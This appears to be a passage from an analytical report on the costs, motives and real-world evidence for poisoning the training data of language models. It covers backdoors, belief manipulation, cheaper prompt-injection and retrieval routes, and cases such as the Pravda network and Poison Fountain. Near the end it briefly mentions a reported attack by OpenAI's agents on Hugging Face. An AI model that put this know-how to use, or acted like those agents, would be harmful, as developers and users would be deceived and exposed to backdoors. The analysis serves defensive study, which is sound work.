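An attacker can cheaply guard against the chance loss of individual samples by posting more comments. If each sample's inclusion were independent of the others, an attacker who aimed for an expected 277 surviving samples would have about a 95% chance of getting at least 250. The number of surviving samples would typically vary by about 17 either way (the square root of 277), and 250 is about 1.6 times that distance below the average. Raising the target from 250 to 277 means posting about 7,000 comments instead of 6,300, which costs $7 more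 at a cent each.

Posting more comments doesn't help an attacker if the developer makes a single decision that removes them all, such as blocking the platform the attacker used, stripping out comments or adding a step that deletes this kind of poison. If the probability of such a decision is f, the attack's chance of success can't exceed 1 − f. With f at 30%, the limit is 70% whether the attacker posts 7,000 comments or 7 million.

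The attacker can improve the odds by using several routes. If k routes fail independently and each supplies enough poison alone, the chance that at least one works is

1 − f^k

or about 97% for three routes that each have a 30% chance of failing. Three comment campaigns might still be affordable, but independent routes are hard to find. In the count by Graf and colleagues, WordPress accounted for 79% of the pages that accepted comments without an account. A developer who removes comments from every page would block the other platforms too.

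Developers often score a large pool of fine-tuning examples and train only on the best. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) shows that the choice of scoring method can greatly affect how much poison gets through. A method called DEITA made the share of insecure code 6.67 times larger than it was before selection. That is the maximum possible when a developer keeps the top 15% of examples, so practically every poison sample got in. Another method, IFD, rejected all of the insecure code. But when the poison consisted of examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests, IFD multiplied its share by about 6, while DEITA slightly reduced it.

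An attacker who doesn't know which method the developer uses could therefore have an inclusion probability of nearly 100% or zero. The average, about 50%, would be wrong in either case. The example also shows that a quality filter can make an attack cheaper, because it can increase the attacker's share of the data, which would have stayed the same without selection.

A failed attempt can also make later ones less likely to succeed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) makes this point about attackers who probe a finished model with many inputs. Studies often treat all probes alike, but one that triggers an alarm may lead to blocked addresses, limits on further requests or a human review. Even a few hundred such probes can alert the defender. A moderator who notices one planted comment can also search for the rest, so posting slowly from many accounts may be worth the extra expense.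 In the social media experiment, Bluesky eventually removed every account the researchers had created for their posts.

### Models of a rational attacker

Economic models of attacks on machine learning usually simplify the attacker's spending. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker decides whether to poison data from connected vehicles and a defender decides whether to deploy protection. The attacker's payoff is the probability of success minus a cost, so an attack with a cost of 0.3 is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. The model fixes the number of compromised vehicles in advance, so it can't show how much an attacker would spend to compromise more.

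*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) models an attacker who doesn't know how strict the defender's filter will be. The defender benefits from varying the strictness at random, which makes it harder to design samples that barely pass the filter. But the model is a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Real attacks can leave both sides worse off, for example when the attacker spends more than the damage is worth.

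Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, studied attacks on finished models, including economic factors for both sides and the accuracy that defences sacrifice on normal inputs. They concluded that the most influential factor in practice might be the maximum number of hostile inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which includes poisoning, argues that whether a more robust model is worth building depends on how much an attack would cost the defender and how often attacks happen.

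The simplest rule comes from *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), which also studies finished models. An attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost exceeds some margin τ. A poisoner can't be sure of the gain, so the rule has to include the probability of success, s:

s · G − C > τ

G is the value of a successful attack and C is the total cost of the attempt. With the fixed costs above and 6,300 comments at 5 cents each, C is about $12,000. If the attacker has a one in five chance of success and will accept any average profit, however small, G has to be more than $60,000.

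## Who would gain, and whether other attacks are cheaper

An attacker who risks punishment needs more than $60,000 from a $12,000 attack with a one in five chance of success. If q is the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows, the condition for going ahead becomes

s · G > C + q · L

L can include a fine, a prison sentence or lost customers. With a 5% chance of losing $100,000, the expected penalty is $5,000, so G has to exceed $85,000. If the attacker also has to wait three years for the gain and discounts future gains by 10% a year, G has to exceed about $113,000 (85,000 × 1.1³).

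An attack with a positive expected profit may still be a poor choice if another method has a higher one. Suppose poisoning costs $12,000 and has a 20% chance of earning $100,000, with no penalty or delay. Its expected profit is 0.2 × $100,000 − $12,000 = $8,000. A method that costs $500 and has a 10% chance of earning the same amount has an expected profit of $9,500.

An attacker who can afford both might still add poisoning as a backup, but whether that is worth the money depends a lot on how often the cheap method fails. If it fails 90% of the time, poisoning adds 0.9 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $18,000 in expected value, which is more than it costs. If it fails half the time, poisoning adds $10,000, which is less than it costs.

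### Who might pay

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Attacker | What success is worth | How long they can wait | How precise the effect must be | Whether they could tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Profit on extra sales | Months | The right brand for the right product | Partly, by asking the model |
| State seeking influence | Political, with no market price | Years, unless there is an election | A general slant may be enough | Partly, by asking the model |
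| Criminal seeking a backdoor | Stolen money or data | Weeks or months | Exact | Yes, by using the trigger |
| State seeking a backdoor | Intelligence, or the power to disrupt | Years | Exact | Yes, if it can reach the model |
| Rival AI company | Customers who switch | One generation of models | Harm to one developer only | Rarely |
| Protester | Damage to AI companies, or the act of resisting | Indefinitely | Almost any harm will do | Rarely |

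**Sellers** have an obvious motive, but the case for paying is probably weak. At a cent per comment, planting a brand preference in a large model would cost about $14,000, including planning and trial runs, if success depends on the number of poison samples, and more than $300,000 if it depends on their share of the data. At the lowest poisoning rate that Graf and colleagues tested, their largest model's preference shifted by only 2.3 percentage points after fine-tuning.

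Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a year about a type of product. The experiment did not test product recommendations, but if they shifted by the same amount, 23,000 answers would change. If 1% of those led to a sale with a profit of $20, the seller would gain $4,600 a year. With a profit of $1,000 per sale, the gain would be $230,000, but people making such large purchases usually check more than one source.

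Poisoning looks more worthwhile for a seller who publishes promotional articles anyway, because the marketing budget has already paid for the text. Such poisoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising, and the seller has little reason to fear a penalty. The seller can check which brand a new model recommends, but a favourable answer might come from good reviews rather than the articles.

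**States seeking influence** that already run automated accounts to reach human readers could also use them to post text for crawlers at little extra cost. Graf and colleagues modelled their attack on propaganda campaigns of this kind, in which one operator controls many accounts, but they caution that the best sites and wording for crawlers may differ. States have little to fear from foreign courts, and they can wait years for an attack to change how people see an issue such as a border dispute.

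A state might also want to stop a model from discussing a topic. Graf and colleagues mention an attacker who does this by making the model produce nonsense after certain phrases. A dissident's name would be an obvious trigger. But a real name, unlike an invented phrase, appears in plenty of clean text, so 250 poisoned documents might not be enough. Users would also soon notice if a chatbot produced gibberish whenever they typed the name.

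A backdoor is worth more to an attacker in an agent that can act than in a chatbot that only writes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful actions an agent could take before a human steps in, including accessing files, stealing credentials, running code and carrying out financial operations. Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens to plant a backdoor of this kind.

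If each comment were 50 tokens long, two million would have to survive filtering, so the attacker would have to post about 51 million. At a cent each, they would cost about $513,000. The attacker would also need other routes, because 51 million comments is far more than the million pages that Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. With a one in five chance of success, the backdoor would have to be worth about $2.6 million for the attacker to break even, or less if less poison were enough.

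A criminal who took $2,500 from each victim, as in the cryptocurrency scam that Chen and colleagues described, would need more than 1,000 victims to recover that sum. The criminal would also have to wait for a new model and hope that enough of the right people used it. Publishing fake documentation, as those scammers did, would suit the criminal better because it can fool programmers who find it themselves, so it earns money whether or not any model learns it. The scammers can also tell that it works when payments arrive.

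A backdoor could be worth far more to a state. If an intelligence service valued one at $10 million, spending the same $513,000 would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were just over 5%. But the service couldn't choose which organisations adopt the poisoned model, and its own government might be among them. Anyone else who discovered the trigger could also use it.

**A rival AI company** seems the least likely to poison training data. Poison on the open web reaches every developer who uses the same crawl. The company could remove it from its own data because it knows what to look for, but the poison would also harm developers it didn't mean to target. To poison only one competitor's data, the company would need a contractor or an insider. A backdoor with a rare trigger would drive away few of the competitor's customers, while a general loss of quality would probably show up in tests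 before release. If an employee revealed the attack, the company could lose far more than it had hoped to gain.

**Protesters** can have a reason to act even when the attack is almost certain to fail. If they value the attempt itself at B, the condition becomes

B + s · G > C + q · L

and B alone may be enough. Someone who enjoys feeding nonsense to crawlers, or wants to make crawling more expensive, doesn't need to know whether any model learned from it. Their own labour and a cheap website may be the only costs. This makes protesters hard to deter by lowering the chance of success, but it also gives them less reason to do the patient testing that an effective attack requires.

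### Cheaper ways to influence or corrupt a model

Businesses are already trying to make AI assistants favour them, using a method that costs almost nothing. In February 2026, Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it is a form of prompt injection and doesn't alter the training data.

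Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. Free tools generate the links, and a company can add the button to its site by installing a plugin. Every case involved real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and the risk to these businesses' reputations evidently did not stop them. This is good evidence that sellers want to bias AI recommendations and will use a hidden method to do it, but it doesn't show how many would pay for a slow and uncertain one.

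Microsoft does not give success rates. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. The technique also reaches only one user at a time, after that user clicks, but a seller can test it in minutes on their own account.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a document, email or web page and wait for an assistant to read it. If the assistant searches the web before answering, they can instead publish an ordinary page that makes the claim they want repeated. The page can work as soon as a search engine lists it, and it doesn't have to pass a pretraining filter. Attackers can ask the assistant a question, see whether it cites the page and reword the page if it doesn't. But the page has to outrank competing pages, and it stops working if the search engine drops it. These limits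 are easier to accept than a two-year wait for a seller with a new product or a state trying to influence an election.

Someone who wants a backdoor can publish a tampered open model. The attacker then controls all of the training, can check that the backdoor works before release and doesn't have to get anything past another developer's filters. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who puts a backdoor in a model that others build on doesn't need to alter their data.

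The attacker still has to persuade people to download the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that versions without safety training circulate in underground communities, so some people do take altered models from strangers. But a well-known laboratory won't build its next product on an unknown person's upload, so this method can't reach most chatbot users. Attackers may not need a subtle backdoor, because a model file that runs malicious code on the victim's computer gives them control immediately. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a press report of 100 models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code.

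Ordinary hacking often gets the same result with less work. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* gives the example of an attacker who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Altering the scan so that a model misreads it is much harder than altering the medical record, and both require access to the hospital's systems. The example is about fooling a finished model, but the reasoning also applies to someone who breaks into a company to poison its data. That intruder could steal the data, sell the access or demand a ransom, and get paid long before a poisoned model was released.

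### What only poisoning offers

Poisoning can reach every user of a model, including people who never click a suspicious link and people who run the model offline. This can make up for a weak effect. Suppose 5,000 people click a seller's button and half of them, 2,500 people, get a changed recommendation. If poisoning changed 2.3% of recommendations, it would influence as many people once about 109,000 had asked the model a similar question. A popular chatbot could easily have that many. The argument fails if the 2.3-point change was mostly noise or if a commercial model's post-training removes the effect.

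The effect of poisoning is also hard to undo. A company can change its assistant's memory handling in a day, but Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison from pretraining may require retraining the model from scratch. A developer who knows the trigger can block it in users' requests much more easily, so a backdoor's persistence helps the attacker mainly while the trigger stays secret. A planted belief has no single phrase to block. But companies replace their models often, so even an undiscovered effect may not last long unless the poison stays in data they reuse.

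An attacker who poisons training data to plant a belief doesn't need access to the model when it is used. The same is true of a backdoor whose trigger appears naturally, such as a file path on the victim's computer. This is an advantage against systems that outsiders can't send messages to, such as a model that summarises documents inside a government office. The attacker could instead plant a web page for such a model to read, but only if the model reads the open web. The advantage is much smaller against a public chatbot, which anyone can message.

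### The dispute over realism

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Academic attacks often use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change a model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so security staff have given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

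In the slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues describe data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,000 web pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and others that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades. The researchers also looked at a contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. The teams that came first and third relied on their knowledge of phishing.

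They criticize the research literature for rarely measuring cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, they classed 88 as work on attacks against machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. They argue that an attacker will choose the cheapest strategy that reaches the goal, but concede that they cannot yet prove the answer to the question in their title.

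*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. It says that real attackers cannot see such a system's gradients, and that random changes requiring no knowledge of the model are the most practical attack. Both works mainly discuss attempts to fool a finished model. Their point about simple tactics is a reason to doubt that real attackers would use the carefully optimised poison samples in much of the literature. It doesn't rule out all data poisoning, because posting comments or buying an expired domain requires no gradients either.

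Access is another reason to doubt that attackers would choose poisoning. Grosse and colleagues found that 39.5% of respondents let outsiders send inputs to their models, about six times the share that let outsiders access training data. An attacker who needs only one wrong output will usually find the inputs easier to reach. But Grosse and colleagues also found that every type of attack they studied, including poisoning, was possible at some companies, and they conclude that companies need defences because some attacks require little access.

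*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning*, a conference paper published in 2025, is more sceptical. It rates poisoning as "unrealistic" for an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the system and "impractical" for one with full knowledge. It gives each of the three a probability of roughly zero. These ratings are the authors' judgements about the average company, and the paper says a particular target may face a higher risk.

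The paper's search for real cases found no poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge. But it left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. The search could therefore have missed the simple kind of poisoning that Apruzzese and colleagues would expect. The paper also argues that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to put that effort elsewhere. This argument is weaker for a language model if 250 documents are enough to poison it.

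Its break-even rule for defenders has a similar problem. The rule compares a normal model with a robust one, which attackers can't fool but which makes more ordinary mistakes. If A is the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust, and all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

z < A · p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to defend against them. This limit makes sense when each attack causes one mistake. But a single poisoning campaign could affect answers to many innocent users, so the share of hostile inputs is a poor measure of the harm.

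Researchers now have a stronger reply to sceptics who say they grant attackers too much access. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that expired domains give attackers a way into training data. In the slides of his 2023 talk, Carlini told anyone who had downloaded one of the affected image datasets in the previous six months that they had trusted him not to poison it. Graf and colleagues largely answer the sceptics' complaint by assuming an attacker who can only use the web as anyone else does. They name the attacker's possible aims but don't estimate what any of them would be worth, so their work is of little help in judging motive.

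The falling cost of generating text supports the reply less than it first appears to. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that generating text now costs next to nothing, and they quote prices of $0.75 to $2.50 per million input tokens for two of OpenAI's models. But writing the poison was already cheap, and the same models make other attacks cheaper too, for example by helping criminals write convincing phishing emails for many victims at once. The fall in the number of documents an attack needs matters more, because it lowers the cost of placing the poison.

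Agents change the value of a successful poisoning attack more than its cost. A backdoor in a model that can move money or run code could be worth a great deal, which makes poisoning more worthwhile even if the chance of success is low. But agents also read web pages and use outside tools, and Zhang, Li and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer such tools. An attacker who controls a page or tool that an agent uses may be able to misdirect the agent the same day. Poisoning has the advantage only where the attacker can't tamper with the pages or tools the agent uses.

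A well-funded state doesn't need a profit, so it might try an attack that fails the commercial test. It could treat $12,000 for a simple backdoor as a cheap experiment and run several at once. It also has hackers, propagandists and perhaps employees inside the companies it wants to influence, and each of them may get results faster. But since the state can afford to use them all and still try poisoning, a cheaper substitute is much weaker evidence against poisoning by a state than against poisoning by a seller or a criminal.

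## Poisoning attempts seen in practice

A report of a poisoning attack may not prove that whoever published the text meant it for a model, that the text entered a training set, or that it changed the resulting model. It also matters who established the facts, because campaigners, security firms and AI companies all have reasons to exaggerate or play down an attack.

### Searching for poisoned image domains

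Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone could buy lapsed domains listed in image datasets, then checked whether an attacker had already done so. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the datasets' release and now served different images.

The original CC-3M images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, only one fitted the pattern. A domain squatter, who buys names to resell them, had taken it over and returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to a file, flagged two more domains. In both cases, the original owner had only let the registration lapse, and the pictures were the same but re-encoded.

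For LAION-400M, the researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images. Judging by these summaries, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by August 2022, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

This search could have missed many poisoning attempts. If the researchers inspected 3,000 domains, 2,300 of them chosen at random, finding nothing would still be consistent (at the usual 95% level) with 0.13% of the changed domains being malicious, or about 5,500. The CC-3M search left out domains with ten images or fewer, and the similarity test would miss an image that an attacker had altered only slightly. The search would also miss a hacked website, because its owner stays the same. The last download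 they checked dates from August 2022, before they published the technique, so the search could not have detected anyone copying it after publication.

### Filters that learn from their users

Older and clearer reports describe attempts against spam filters and malware scanners, which learn from material that users send in. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". The intent is clear and the report comes from the company that was attacked, but Bursztein did not describe any lasting effect on the filter.

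The malware case is more disputed. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files. They said staff added malicious code to ordinary files and submitted them anonymously to a service that shares samples between antivirus companies. Kaspersky denied it. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause false alarms in their products, which supports the claim that somebody did this but not that it was Kaspersky.

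Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a famous example of poisoning, though not a strong one. Users tried to make it post racist messages in 2016, but some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which requires no learning.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the suspected campaign against language models that has had the most attention. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a model for European languages, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own articles.

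In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. Its German-language site alone published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to an analysis by the broadcaster NDR, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

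Researchers infer that the network is aimed at AI systems mainly because it publishes so much but has so few readers. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Centrum.cz names Yevgeny Shevchenko as the network's founder and operator, so Dougan's remark is only indirect evidence of the network's purpose.

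Sadeghi and Blachez asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as an effect on training data. NewsGuard's own summary instead refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning web pages a chatbot finds by searching while it answers.

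Most of the evidence points to retrieval. Chatbots linked to Pravda pages, as they do with pages they have just looked up. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. A company can stop its chatbot from quoting sites by blocking them from search results, but it can't remove them from a model that has already learned from them.

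Some of the false stories are also too recent for a model to have learned them in training. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in mid-July 2026 about false claims from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. One claim blamed Ukraine for damaging a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June. A chatbot that repeated this claim a month later almost certainly found it online. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

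### Do chatbots just lack better sources?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots cite Pravda pages for an innocent reason, which is that reliable sources have written almost nothing on the topic. They call this gap a data void. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site.

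Of those 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. That way of counting may explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%, though the prompts also differed.

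Their evidence against deliberate manipulation is less convincing. They reason that a network exploiting data voids would focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that republishes almost everything will fill many voids without having to find them. Counting links also measures only retrieval, since a model influenced in training could repeat a claim without citing anything.

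Later studies support part of the explanation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. About 70% of the relevant answers contained contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The chatbots in NPR's test did far better, probably because they could find accurate reporting on most of the stories in that test.

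However, data voids can't fully explain why AI assistants cite sources owned or influenced by hostile states. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) covers 18,263 answers from four assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited such sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The assistants cited them most often on well-documented topics. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the citations mainly to how assistants choose sources, not to coordinated interference.

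The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations in that study (44 of 4,531, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*). Although the network set out to influence AI answers, the assistants cited it far less often than Russia's foreign ministry and the state news outlet Sputnik, which publish openly under their own names.

### Pravda pages in training data

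None of these audits can establish whether Pravda articles have changed a model through training. The best evidence on that question comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site and found 37 up to November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Each monthly Common Crawl release holds about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages is roughly 0.00017% of a year's releases. That share, measured before any filtering, is about a sixth of the lowest poisoning rate at which Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation. The share could be much higher among pages on one subject, such as a Ukrainian village that few other sites mention. DFRLab points out that 250 documents have been enough to compromise a model, but those documents created a simple backdoor and did not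 change what the model's answers favour.

DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore tested older propaganda, giving the model the opening of an article to see whether it would produce the rest.

The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had captured it at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though the model could have learned it from copies on other sites. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the false claims when asked a question. RT wrote the article for human readers, and there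 is no sign that anyone meant to influence a model.

Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had almost 10,000 pages in Common Crawl during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its text. Common Crawl also archived pages from Glassbridge, a group of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, but mostly without the articles, which load with code that Common Crawl doesn't run. Press releases on the same sites don't depend on that code, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster.

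At least one developer, the *TildeOpen LLM* team, has removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions. The team believes that no one had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way before. The removal was a precaution and doesn't show that the network had affected any earlier model.

### State media without a poisoning campaign

Openly published state media makes up much more of the training data than Pravda pages do. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for articles from state outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. It found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media, about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages in Common Crawl, even though FineWeb includes only pages that passed its filters. The 8.26 million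 pages span 12 years and include some articles more than once.

State media made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, government-controlled outlets produced nearly 60% of the state media pages. In English, their share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since late 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers, which increased governments' share without any effort on their part.

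In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated articles in training data and showed that further pretraining on them made models more favourable to China's government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. This comparison is weaker evidence than the pretraining experiment, because answers in two languages can differ for many reasons besides state media in the training data.

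A government that controls its media shapes the text that models learn from, even if its officials never consider AI. Waight and colleagues call this "institutional influence". The result resembles belief manipulation and gives states a reason to influence models deliberately, but it isn't evidence that any state has done so.

### Deliberate sabotage

Some people openly say they want to damage AI models. In January 2024, computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that artists can use to make tiny changes to their pictures before posting them. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word and might, for example, draw a cat when asked for a dog. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator.

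Nightshade's team said people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. We can't tell from this how many altered pictures people posted or how many reached a training set, and there is no public evidence that these pictures have changed a commercial model. The team said it wanted to make training on unlicensed art more expensive, which Nightshade could do simply by making developers check their images.

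Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, does something similar with text and code. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who work in AI development came up with it. They ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to pages of faulty material. A reader in the Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain* summed up the project's message as "AI is a threat, and here is how we push back."

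Poison Fountain's supporters want to supply a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). At about four bytes per token, that would be 250 billion tokens a day, nearly as much text as Souly and colleagues used to train their largest models. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that Common Crawl captured only 14 distinct Poison Fountain documents in the first half of 2026. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

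Nobody has published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on a model. Filtering may not protect much against its code, since most of the faulty files passed the one code pipeline that researchers tried.

### Companies that want a recommendation

Commercial attempts to influence AI answers are common, but the documented ones mostly target what a chatbot reads while answering rather than its training data. The hidden "remember this company" prompts that Microsoft found on business websites work this way. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots must have read the page while answering, because no company could have collected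 it, trained a new model on it and released that model in a day.

A growing industry sells this kind of influence as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of adjusting web content so that AI assistants find and cite it more often. The British think tank Demos has warned about it, according to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, and distinguishes poisoning the pages a chatbot retrieves from poisoning its training data. Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 16.6% of the answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread its propaganda, and 52% rejected the claims.

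Demos thinks hostile states could use the same skills as GEO companies, but doesn't accuse the companies of working for such states. Promotional pages may also end up in training data as a side effect. The scam documentation that Chen and colleagues studied probably ended up there too, although the scammers seem to have written it to fool programmers.

### Reading the lack of confirmed cases

The table grades the main cases.

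| Case | Aimed at training? | In a training set? | Model changed? | Who established it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed image domains | No attacker found | No malicious images found | No evidence | Carlini and colleagues |
| Gmail spam reports, 2017–18 | Yes | Users submitted them as feedback | Not reported | Google |
| False malware samples | Probably, by someone | Samples reached antivirus companies | False alarms reported | Reuters; Kaspersky denied involvement |
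| Pravda network | Probably at AI systems, perhaps only at retrieval | In Common Crawl, otherwise unknown | No evidence | NewsGuard, DFRLab |
| Chinese state media | No evidence | Yes | Yes, in experiments | Waight and colleagues |
| Cryptocurrency scam pages | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Chen and colleagues |
| Nightshade | Yes | Unknown | Only in the creators' tests | Its creators |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | 14 documents in Common Crawl | Not measured | *Anti-AI in the Wild* |
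| GEO and promotional pages | Mostly at retrieval | Not needed | No evidence | Journalists, Demos, Microsoft |

None of these cases has both clear intent to poison training data and proof that a large commercial language model changed as a result. No laboratory appears to have reported in 2026 that an outsider had poisoned one of its released models. The closest report is OpenAI's account of a research model that trained while agents were leaving each other notes, but it involved no outside attacker.

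How much this absence tells us depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. Let a be the probability, before looking at the record, that a successful attack has happened, and d the probability that the public would have learned of it. If there are no confirmed cases, the probability falls to

a(1 − d) / (1 − a·d)

Suppose a is 50%. If an attack would become public 80% of the time, the empty record lowers the probability to 17%. If it would become public only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

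For backdoors, d is probably low. 凤凰网 reports that the file-path backdoor Hu and colleagues planted never activated on ordinary command requests. A developer running normal tests would therefore have seen nothing wrong. Open models aren't much easier to check. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned fine-tuning examples to make an open model write vulnerable code for less than $100. According to the article, there are few reliable ways to tell whether someone has manipulated a model.

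Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data either. DFRLab had to use an old model because few companies release large models in the raw form its test requires. A laboratory that found poisoned data would have little reason to announce it, because the news could worry customers and show other attackers what had worked. It could instead quietly remove the data and train again. OpenAI did publish a detailed account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that attack had an outside victim who could report it.

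Secrecy isn't evidence that hidden attacks exist, because a perfectly hidden backdoor would leave the same public record as no backdoor at all. Attackers may also claim more than they achieve. Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A protest group that announces a daily target in terabytes has a similar incentive to exaggerate.

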